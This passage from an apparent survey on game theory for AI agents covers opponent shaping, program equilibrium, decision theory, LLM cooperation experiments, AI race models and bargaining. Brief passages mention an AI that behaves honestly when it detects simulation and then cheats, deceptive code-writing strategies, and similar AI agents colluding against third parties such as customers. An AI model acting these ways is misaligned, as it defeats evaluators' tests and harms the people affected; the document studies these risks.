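Small language models are open to extortion too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of copies of a two-billion-parameter model to play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. A naive learner updated after every game, while a shaper updated only after five games and could see a running count of past outcomes, so the shaper could learn how its play affected the naive learner's updates. Two naive learners earned 1.00 each per round. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and the naive learner 0.10.

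The partner could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting, so the shaper was exploiting flaws in how its partner learned, not just extorting a player who responds well. Shaping can also help both players. In a stag hunt, where both do best by coordinating on the riskier option, a shaper raised both players' earnings from 1.30 to 3.96.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, produced cooperation without separate naive learners. They used in-context learning, in which a trained network adapts to what it has seen so far in a game without changing its parameters. Each agent played 100-round games, half against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent whose randomly drawn chances of cooperating depended only on the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer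 it from the opponent's moves.

Weis and colleagues trained agents against a mix of opponents, some of them simple, and the agents learned to identify an opponent's strategy and adapt to it within a single game. This made them open to extortion, much as naive learners are, and the pressure to extort one another eventually led them to cooperate. They did so under two training methods, one of which treats the other agents as part of the environment, so a naive training rule can produce agents that infer how their opponents play. When Weis and colleagues told the agents whom they were facing, or removed the simple opponents, the agents ended in mutual defection.

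Weis and colleagues suggest that language models, which already learn in context and train on varied material, could come to cooperate in the same way. This is a conjecture, because their agents were small networks playing one game. In one of their tests, two agents that had already learned extortion trained against each other with the simpler method, and some pairs began to cooperate but then fell back into defection. The fixed length of the games is another reason for caution, because players who know which round is the last have an incentive to defect in it, then in the round before, and so on back to the start. The small networks didn't reason this way, but more capable agents might.

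## Agents that read, simulate or resemble one another

Learners that shape one another usually have to infer how their partners behave from past moves. Software agents can sometimes find out much more, because one program may read another's source code, run a copy of it before deciding, or know that both use the same underlying model. This undermines Nash's test for equilibrium, which is whether any player could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. If firm 2's program reads firm 1's code, rewriting that code can change firm 2's output. Two agents that are copies can't influence each other, but each agent's choice is strong evidence of what the other will choose.

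When programs read each other's code, an analyst can keep Nash equilibrium and apply it to the choice of program instead of the choice of move. Resemblance is harder to analyze because the analyst has to decide whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, and philosophers have long disagreed about that.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium in 2004. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes it as a game between designers. Each designer submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as text and then chooses a move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither designer could earn more by submitting a different one.

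In a one-round prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's text, a designer can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both designers submit this program, both programs cooperate and each designer earns 3. A designer who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the designers' game, without repetition or an enforceable contract. Defection is still the best response to cooperation, but a designer can no longer switch to it without making the other program defect too. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

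Matching text exactly is brittle. An extra space, a renamed variable or a translation into another programming language breaks the match, even if the program behaves the same. Two companies that had this idea independently would almost certainly write different code, so their programs would defect against each other.

A sturdier program checks what the other program would do. If two programs each run the other and copy its move, the simulations never end and neither program moves. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations is about 20 programs long on average and always ends in cooperation, which every program back up the chain then copies.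 Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time, so the defector earns 1.2 on average, whereas a cooperator would have earned 3.

Programs can also search for proofs about each other. Critch and colleagues study one that cooperates if it finds a proof, at most *k* characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof checker is sound, no opponent can exploit it. Two copies of the program cooperate if *k* is large enough. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove that "a proof of *S* would make *S* true", then it can prove *S*. Let *S* be "both programs cooperate". A short enough proof of *S* would lead both programs to cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds and the proof exists.

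The mirror-image program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The same argument, with "both programs defect" as *S*, shows that two copies still defect against each other when *k* is large. When *k* is 10, the program can't prove that an opponent written to defect will defect, so it cooperates and earns nothing. Critch and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to assume that designers are in equilibrium if they can't foresee the result of a single game between their programs.

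*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) raises further problems. Full transparency is rare, and it is hard to train a neural network that takes another network of the same size as its input. Transparency also creates many equilibria, some worse for everyone than the ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the duopoly, suppose each firm submits a program that produces 55 units if the other program's text matches its own and 120 if it doesn't. The price is then 10 and each firm earns 550, about a third of the Cournot profit. Neither firm can gain by changing its program, because its rival would then produce 120 and drive the price to zero.

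*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats language models as approximate interpreters, which estimate what a program will do without running it or proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs that could read each other, and found cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies. Deception is a particular risk with approximate readers because misleading code that couldn't fool an exact simulation can fool a reader that only estimates what the code does.

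### Paying to simulate the other player

In the trust game of Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can pay to simulate a company's AI system before entrusting her $100,000 to it. If the system is honest, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it is dishonest, Alice loses her $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. If she declines to entrust the money, both get nothing.

Let simulation cost 7, and let *d* be the probability that the system is dishonest. Her expected gains are

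- 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* if she trusts it blindly, and
- 25(1 − *d*) − 7 if she simulates it and trusts it only if it is honest.

These are equal when *d* is 0.07. The company earns 25 if it is honest. If it cheats, it earns 150 when Alice trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, so it is indifferent between honesty and cheating when she trusts blindly one time in six. In this equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six and the company cheats 7 per cent of the time.

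Alice wouldn't simulate more often if simulation were cheaper. At a cost of 1, she would still simulate five times in six, because that rate keeps the company indifferent between cheating and not cheating. But the company would cheat only 1 per cent of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise from 16.25 to 23.75.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle, simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players. In zero-sum games, however, only the simulator can gain. In matching pennies, for example, a player who could simulate the other without losing any payoff would always win. Simulation can harm both players if cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy. In some games, the best outcome requires that simulating reduce the simulator's payoff, but not by so much that it never simulates.

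These results assume that the simulator always plays a best response to what it learns. Best responding makes honesty advantageous in the trust game but leads both players to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld's program avoids this problem because its designer has committed it to copying the predicted move, even when defecting would earn more.

Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the AI system can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or can't act on that knowledge. A system that could do both might behave honestly in the test and then take Alice's money, so her $7,000 would buy no protection.

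### When the other player thinks alike

Suppose now that two players can't read or simulate each other. They choose once, at the same time, but they tend to think alike. Let *p* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. With the usual payoffs, a player can expect

- 3*p* if it cooperates, and
- *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p* if it defects.

Cooperating has the higher conditional expected payoff when 3*p* exceeds 5 − 4*p*, which happens when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. For exact copies *p* is 1, so the expected payoff is 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

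Evidential decision theory recommends the action an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken, so it recommends cooperating when *p* is above 5/7. Causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects. Its defenders object that one player's cooperation can be evidence of the other's but does not cause it. Defecting earns more against either move, so they conclude that it is better whatever *p* is.

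Evidential decision theorists reply that exact copies can never reach the outcomes worth 5 and 0, so an agent that knows it faces a copy should ignore them. Two evidential agents earn 3 each, while two causal agents earn 1 each. A causal theorist can answer that the evidential agents just had better partners, and that either of them would have earned 5 by defecting. But it is hard to see how one copy could have defected while the other, running the same program on the same inputs, cooperated. The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice, and higher earnings don't settle that. Functional decision theory, a third position, treats the choices of exact copies as logically tied, so an agent in effect chooses for every copy of its decision procedure.

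A developer can sometimes avoid the dispute by writing one rule that every copy will follow. Writing the rule causes all the copies to follow it, so even a causal decision theorist could recommend "cooperate with exact copies". The dispute still matters when an agent has to decide without such a rule. If users can secretly alter their own copies, a user may also gain by making theirs defect. Similarity also doesn't always help, since the copies that crowded onto one road would have done better by choosing differently.

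The threshold of 5/7 assumes that a player who doesn't match does the opposite. If the other player instead follows the same reasoning with probability *b* and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 3*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so the threshold falls to 1/3. An agent told that its partner is "60 per cent similar" therefore also needs to know what the partner does in the other 40 per cent of cases. The agent should defect if the partner then makes the opposite choice, and cooperate if the partner then defects regardless.

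Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for agents that reason like this. Suppose all players use strategy *s*. A player who considers switching to another strategy expects each other player to make the same switch with probability *b* and to stay with *s* otherwise. The players are in a similarity equilibrium if no switch would raise a player's expected payoff under this assumption. This is a Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0, and when *b* is 1 the players must be using the strategy that gives the highest payoff when everyone uses it.

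The definition also works for the duopoly. A firm that produces *q* and considers switching to *x* expects a profit of

*x*(120 − *x* − [*bx* + (1 − *b*)*q*]).

No switch looks profitable when *q* is 120/(3 + *b*), which gives the Cournot output of 40 when *b* is 0 and the joint monopoly output of 30 when *b* is 1. Two firms that each think they are alone in the market follow the same formula, with the correlation between their experiments in place of *b*. Firms in a similarity equilibrium know about the rival and deliberately account for its likely response, but an observer who saw only prices could not tell the two cases apart. Customers pay more in both cases. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against third parties.

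Similarity can support cooperation without any evidential reasoning if the agents can observe a measure of it that depends on their design. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, each designer picks a threshold, and the designer's program cooperates if the measured difference between the programs is no greater than that threshold. This measure is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. In this example, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5. If both designers pick a threshold of 1, their programs always cooperate and earn 3 each. If one designer lowers the threshold to 0.9, that designer's program defects 20 per cent of the time. The gap also makes the other program defect 10 per cent of the time, and the first designer's average payoff falls to 2.9.

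With the usual payoff of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, the same cut would raise the designer's average to 3.08, so this equilibrium depends on the payoffs and the noise. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that a suitably chosen measure, even one with only two values, can support every cooperative outcome that full transparency can. Learning to use such a measure is harder. When they trained two randomly initialized neural networks to respond to each other, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies reached partial cooperation.

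### Agents that predict themselves

In their 2025 framework, Meulemans and colleagues trace the standard prediction of defection to decoupled agency, in which an agent treats its own policy as separate from the world it makes predictions about. An embedded agent instead has beliefs about whole universes that contain both itself and everyone else. It predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe. Suppose such an agent, before deciding, gives these probabilities to the four outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma:

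| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 45% | 5% |
| Agent defects | 5% | 45% |

A decoupled agent uses only the overall chance that its partner cooperates, which is 50 per cent. It expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects. An embedded agent estimates that chance separately for each of its own actions. It expects 2.7 from cooperating, because the partner then cooperates 90 per cent of the time, and only 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates.

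Such beliefs can be reasonable because AI agents often share a base model, or because different agents arrive at similar solutions to the same task. More generally, an agent that favours simple hypotheses gives some weight to similarity from the start, because describing a universe with two copies of one program takes less information than describing one with two unrelated programs. The agent still needs evidence to judge how similar its actual partner is.

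In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given the agents' real similarities. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, the policy only has to be best given what the agent believes about those similarities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents that learn by Bayes' rule come close to playing a subjective embedded equilibrium, provided their beliefs contain a grain of truth. This result doesn't guarantee cooperation, since an agent that believes its partner decides independently will still defect in a one-round game.

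The grain of truth is especially hard to guarantee here, because the universe an agent tries to predict includes the agent and its predictions. Suppose a program queries a predictor about whether the program will output heads with probability above ½. If the program then outputs tails when the answer is yes and heads when it is no, either definite answer is false.

Benja Fallenstein and colleagues solved this problem in 2015 with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program show heads with a probability above ½?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. It must answer correctly unless the probability exactly equals the stated number, in which case it may answer at random. In the example, the oracle says yes half the time, so the program shows heads exactly half the time and the random answer is allowed.

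A fixed-point argument, like the one Nash used, shows that an oracle can be consistent about all such programs at once. Agents that share an oracle can therefore include one another and themselves among the possibilities they consider, without an endless chain of predictions about predictions. No computer can fully implement a reflective oracle, so the result shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle, but not how closely real systems can approach it.

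### What language models do in social dilemmas

Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (August 2026) reported in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents built on foundation models consistently settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan optimally. In their explanation, an agent infers from behaviour that its partner is similar, then treats its own leaning towards cooperation as evidence that the partner will cooperate too.

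Other experiments seem to contradict this. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models in four dilemmas that the models played only once. The modern models defected throughout, whatever their size and whether or not they reasoned before answering. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models and found cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranging from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The experiments differed in how long the agents played and what they knew about each other:

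| Experiment | Play | Information about the partner | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | One round | None about similarity | None among modern models |
| Kundu and colleagues | One round | A similarity score from 0 to 100% | Complete at high scores in six of nine models |
| Affonso | Ten rounds | All earlier moves in the game | 1.5 to 71.5%, depending on the model |
| Meulemans and colleagues | A final decision after earlier play | Histories that reveal similarity | Stable cooperation among planning agents |

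The defection that Tewolde and colleagues found is compatible with evidential reasoning. In their prisoner's dilemma, which had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an evidential agent cooperates only if it thinks its partner is likely enough to make the same choice as it does. That probability must exceed ½ if a partner who doesn't match always defects, and ¾ if such a partner always does the opposite of what the agent does. The models had no information about whether their partner reasoned as they did, so an evidential agent in their position could have assigned a lower probability and defected.

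Kundu and colleagues used the same game and a similar prompt, but added a statement scoring how similar the other agent's decision-making was, as a percentage. Their results are the clearest evidence that information about similarity affects whether models cooperate. Without the statement, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, defected at a score of 0 and switched to full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Even at 100 per cent, its reasoning was that both players would see that defecting is always better, so both would defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

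Some of the models seem to have calculated when cooperation would give them a higher payoff. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, and the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 3 to 6, the predicted threshold for cooperation fell from 50 to 20 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma 4 began to cooperate at much lower scores, as predicted. The models' written reasoning was also mostly about their own payoffs, and rarely about the players' combined payoff.

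Other results suggest that the word "similar" itself affects cooperation. When the prompt described the score as a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as meaningless, while Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. When the prompt described how "different" the agents were, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of zero, and Claude never cooperated.

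A high score can also be badly misleading. Kundu and colleagues had models judge one another's similarity from their answers and explanations on standard tests. All the scores were high, including those for GPT-5.4 mini, which defects whatever the score, so a partner that cooperates with it because of a high score earns nothing. The *p* in the evidential calculation is the probability of making the same choice in this game, and agreement on moral questions or personality tests is a poor substitute for it.

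Affonso's results need a different explanation, because ten rounds give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate early. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the models knew when the game would end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. A player that cooperated only to keep its partner cooperating would behave this way. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, when the partner could no longer respond. Claude's explanations mentioned fairness and mutual benefit, so it may value cooperation, though Affonso allows that it may not have reasoned backwards from the end. Neither possibility requires the model to infer that its partner is similar to it.

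The agents in the August 2026 experiment had information that Tewolde and colleagues' models lacked. According to Kundu and colleagues, each agent saw either the full history of its play with its partner or a record of how both had played against the same third parties. Cooperation after direct play could be ordinary reciprocity. Cooperation after seeing the third-party record is better evidence of similarity inference, because that record can show that two agents behave alike without either having done the other a favour.

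Planning may also matter. Weis and colleagues describe a planner for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that uses one trained network to predict both players. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds for each option, including its own later moves, and then shifts its choice towards the option with the higher average payoff. These forecasts can reflect any link between the two players that the network has learned. A model that answers a prompt directly may instead repeat the textbook argument for defecting, as GPT-5.4 mini did.

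The results are therefore compatible if agents cooperate in a final round when they have evidence that their partner is similar to them and take that evidence into account when deciding. Some models may also cooperate because they value cooperation. How a model decides can change between generations, so a result for one model is a poor guide to its successor. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, more capable models tended to look more favourably on evidential decision theory. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across Google's.

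A direct test would have the same models play a single round, with and without planning, after seeing how their partner had played against third parties. Some partners would be exact copies of the model, and others would be different programs with an equally cooperative record. Models that cooperate because they infer similarity should cooperate more with the copies, while models that are only rewarding good behaviour should treat both kinds of partner alike.

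## A race between AI developers with and without knowledge of rivals

Agents that read, simulate or resemble one another know something about how their rivals decide. AI developers often want simpler information about how strong their rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small model of an AI race to study the effects of this knowledge. They varied only what the teams know about capability, so the model clearly shows how a baseline works as a comparison case. They concluded that the danger increases as the teams know more. That conclusion is fragile, because knowledge of rivals can make disaster less likely if luck matters enough in the race, or if developers can watch one another and respond.

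### The race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number, with every value from 0 to *μ* equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, where *s* is the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

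A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another number, *μ*, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 4, dropping every precaution makes up only a quarter of the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If *μ* is ½, doing so can put the weakest team ahead of the strongest.

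### The baseline: nobody knows anyone's capability

Suppose the teams know *n*, *μ* and *e*, but no team knows any capability, including its own. A team may know its staff and budget and still not know its capability, because it doesn't know how hard the problem is. All the teams are in the same position, so there is a symmetric equilibrium in which they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

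To find *s*, let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*.
2. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The cut therefore gains the team *εse*/*μ*.
3. With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

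*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With two teams, *μ* at 1 and enmity at 1, it is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent, because each team wins less often and so pays less often for its own cuts, while the gain from cutting stays the same.

### What knowledge changes

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, its equilibrium safety level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1.

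If all capabilities are public, only the capability gap *Δ* between the two strongest teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must lower its own safety level below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*. The leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if *Δ* is larger than *e*.

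Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | *μ* | Teams | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
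| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

The race is safest in every row when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Making capabilities public informs teams about themselves as well as their rivals, so the effect of knowing about rivals should be measured against the case where each team knows only its own capability. Compared with that case, knowledge of rivals adds no danger in the first two rows and adds 15 and 12 percentage points in the next two. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 1, it makes the race safer, an exception that Armstrong and colleagues also point out.

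The choice of baseline also affects estimates of a policy's effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies a promise by developers to share extreme profits and, for simplicity, uses only the case with public capabilities. Suppose such a promise cut enmity from 1 to 0.5 in a race between two teams with *μ* at 1. The risk would fall by 25 percentage points if capabilities were public, by 11 if each team knew only its own, and by 50 if neither team knew even its own.

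### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Lax precautions can hurt a team only if it wins. A team that knows it is weak will seldom win, so it has little to lose by taking risks. When enmity is 1, knowing its own capability never makes a team more careful, and it makes a weak team less careful.

Knowledge of rivals raises the risk of disaster when two strong teams learn that they are close in capability. In one example, two teams have capabilities of 3.0 and 2.8, with *μ* at 4 and enmity at 1. If each knows only its own capability, both choose complete safety, because each thinks it is probably well ahead and that cutting safety would seldom change who wins. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

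Public knowledge reduces risk when a weak team is clearly ahead. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.4, a leader that knows only its own capability takes a 25 per cent risk, but one that can see the gap of 1.1 takes none. However, close races are more common than races between two weak teams. With these values, 44 per cent of pairs are close enough to create some risk under public knowledge, while only 25 per cent consist of two teams weak enough to create risk under private knowledge. As *μ* grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close.

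This also explains why, in the last two rows of the table, private knowledge is slightly safer with five teams than with two. The best of five teams is rarely weak. In the other two columns, extra teams never reduce the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. With enough firms, all of them race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value.

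### Knowing a rival's strength and knowing its reasoning

The teams are in Nash equilibrium in all three cases, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when they start to model one another. They might not model one another in any of the cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach equilibrium if each trims its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts, which is how Cournot's firms adjust their output. A team could also calculate the equilibrium in advance, but it would need to know its rivals' enmity and assume that they maximise their payoffs.

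A team can know its rival's capability without knowing how much safety the rival will give up. Suppose the team with capability 2.8 is bound to choose complete safety. The team with capability 3.0 could then also choose complete safety and still win. But if the stronger team knows only its rival's capability and wrongly assumes that the rival will sacrifice safety, it needlessly takes an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

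Knowing how a rival reasons can also reduce the danger when nobody knows anything about capability. Suppose two teams think alike, and each assigns probability *b* to the other matching any change it considers, as in the similarity equilibrium of the previous section. If both cut safety equally, the same team still wins, but with a more dangerous AI. With enmity at 1, the equilibrium safety level becomes *μ*/(2(1 − *b*)). When *μ* is 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent at *b* = 0 to 33 per cent at *b* = ¼ and zero at *b* = ½.

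### When luck matters

In this race the highest score always wins, so two equally strong teams with public capabilities abandon all precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They study two states and let the first win with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × its lead in score)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When *m* is 6, a developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

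At a tie, a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by *m*/4 times the cut. Equally strong states therefore choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. With enmity *e* at 0.9, they choose 0.11 when *m* is 20, 0.37 when *m* is 6, and 1, which means no risk, when *m* is 2. Close rivals thus have much less reason to cut safety when *m* is low and luck matters more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that ignorance is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. The effect of knowing the rival's capability depends on *m*. With *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. The extra danger above 6 is limited, since the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49 per cent in both cases for these values.

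Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built up its own missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that race. The public launch of Sputnik, however, started a race between two close rivals. These cases make the mechanisms plausible but barely test them, because there is only one case for each combination of information and gap, and the countries differed in many other ways. Decisiveness is also hard to measure for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and to rise as progress becomes more predictable.

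### When developers can respond

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety levels once, so they can't make their restraint depend on anyone else's. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The firms can advance only as fast as safety does ("pace"), and each can threaten to race if the other stops pacing.

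Hiding progress makes this harder, because a firm that secretly races can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. As an example, suppose that

- firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year,
- a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent,
- safety advances at half of full speed, and
- the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

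According to Fudenberg and Koh's formula, if that risk is below 5 per cent a year, the firms can't sustain pacing however quickly they see each other's progress. At 7 per cent they can sustain it if progress stays hidden for no more than about two years, and at 9 per cent for no more than about six. At 10 per cent or more, they can sustain it whatever the delay. Racing is also an equilibrium at every delay, so the firms may still race even if they see each other's progress quickly.

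*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), separates what firms see from what they believe about each other's reasoning. In its model, two firms advance until each decides to stop for good. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and it thinks its rival may be an irrational type that never stops. If firms trust each other enough, faster detection helps, because a firm that stops first can expect its rival to follow soon.

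At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. When the average detection delay is more than about 2.3 times the expected time to disaster, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately. When the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 times that expected time, each would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping becomes possible again at shorter delays. A policy that makes developers more transparent could therefore backfire if it does nothing about their distrust.

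Developers also choose what to reveal. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a dangerous capability. The warning helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, which may lead a rival to speed up. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is good evidence that developers react to news of progress, but not that they cut back on safety when they do.

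In Ding's model, voluntary warnings still make an accident less likely if reducing that risk is the laboratory's only reward for publishing, because it wouldn't publish if it expected the rival's response to add more risk than the defences removed. A subsidy weakens this safeguard. Until the rival responds to every warning, doubling the total reward for reporting doubles the number of warnings and quadruples the number of times the rival speeds up. The result also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If it couldn't, news of the laboratory's lead would discourage it, much as a large gap does in the 2013 model.

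There is some experimental evidence that rivals' behaviour matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their own risk of a setback if they won. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference. The findings about opponents and race position are exploratory, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike the shared disaster in the models. The experiment also didn't vary what participants could see of each other, so we can't tell from it whether hiding a rival's progress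 would have made them more careful.

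## Bargaining and commitment measured against a default outcome

When rivals can negotiate, what each can get from a deal depends on the default outcome, which is what they expect to happen if talks fail. Analysts often use a non-cooperative equilibrium as the default, such as the Cournot equilibrium of the duopoly, because each party in it does the best it can alone.

### Dividing the gains

John Nash proposed the standard rule in 1950. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the parties' default payoffs, the Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement (*x*₁, *x*₂) that maximises the product of their gains:

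(*x*₁ − *d*₁)(*x*₂ − *d*₂).

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) reviews two kinds of argument for the Nash bargaining solution. The first starts from conditions that an agreement should meet: the parties leave no gains unused, the result doesn't depend on their names or on the scale of their payoffs, and removing an option they would have rejected changes nothing. Only the Nash solution meets them all. The second models bargaining as a process in which two parties take turns making offers, with a small chance at each step that talks collapse. As that chance shrinks to zero, their equilibrium agreement approaches the Nash solution.

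In the duopoly, the joint monopoly earns the firms 3,600 in total, and they can divide this in any proportion by dividing the 60 units of output. From the Cournot default of 1,600 each, the product to maximise is (*x*₁ − 1,600)(2,000 − *x*₁). It is largest when *x*₁ is 1,800, so each firm produces 30 and gains 200. For other defaults, firm 1 gets

*x*₁ = 1,800 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

| Default | Default profits | Agreed profits | Gain for each firm |
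|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot | 1,600 and 1,600 | 1,800 and 1,800 | 200 |
| Firm 1 leads | 1,800 and 900 | 2,250 and 1,350 | 450 |
| Both try to lead | 0 and 0 | 1,800 and 1,800 | 1,800 |

A firm that would lead if talks failed can claim 37.5 of the 60 units, because its rival has a worse fallback.

### Agents that can never meet

Treutlein applies the Nash solution to agents so far apart in the universe that they can never communicate or affect one another. They might still cooperate through evidential reasoning, if each takes its own help with the others' goals as evidence that they are helping with its goals.

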